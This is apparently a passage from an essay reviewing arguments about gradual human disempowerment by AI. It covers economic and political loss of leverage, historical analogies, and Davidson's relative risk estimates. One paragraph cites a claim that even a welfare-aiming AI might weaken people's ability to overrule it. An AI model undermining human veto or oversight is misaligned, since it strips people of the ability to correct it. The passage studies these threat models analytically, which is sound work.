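People could also lose control without a war or a shortage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen as AI replaces human work and thinking in the economy, culture and the state. Voting and consumer choice would have less effect. People would also lose the less visible protection of being needed by companies and governments. A state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If automated companies paid all the taxes, the state would have much less reason to do so, or to restrain those companies when voters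 complained.

The change could begin while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with independent AI agents, they will compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though their work fits human values less well, values could drift while people still appear to be in charge.

Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud compares humanity with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but still missed out on most of the new wealth. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's online post about the paper, takes the same history as a reason not to worry, because people generally don't regard the aristocracy's decline as bad. But what the aristocrats lost went to other people, and far fewer people would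 have reason to be pleased if AI systems gained at humanity's expense.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks such scenarios leave out society's reactions. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse, but not the protests, conflicts and changes of attitude that could slow it down. He is right that people would probably resist. But a strike works only when employers need the strikers, so people would have to resist before they lost that leverage.

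Relying on AI also does not always mean losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. An airline passenger can't fly the plane, but still chooses where to go. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) regards people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, the passenger would be permanently disempowered only if every airline ignored where people wanted to go and nobody could start a new one.

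According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), even a single AI system that sincerely aimed at human welfare could find it worthwhile to weaken people's ability to overrule it. If so, competition is one of several causes of disempowerment, and having only one system would remove just that cause.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), doubts that competition would disempower everyone unless the AI systems were misaligned. People would lose their wages, but some would still own companies and land, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Davidson expects a few people to become very powerful and everyone else to lose influence. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

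Part of his reason is that only a few countries and companies lead in AI. The dozens of people who control them could ask truthful AI systems where competition was heading and agree to stop. Naam's plural world looks more dangerous in this respect, because thousands of independent developers would find it much harder to agree. When Davidson tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, he imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their models. Fewer companies could agree on limits more easily, but they would also hold more of the power that Naam wants to spread.
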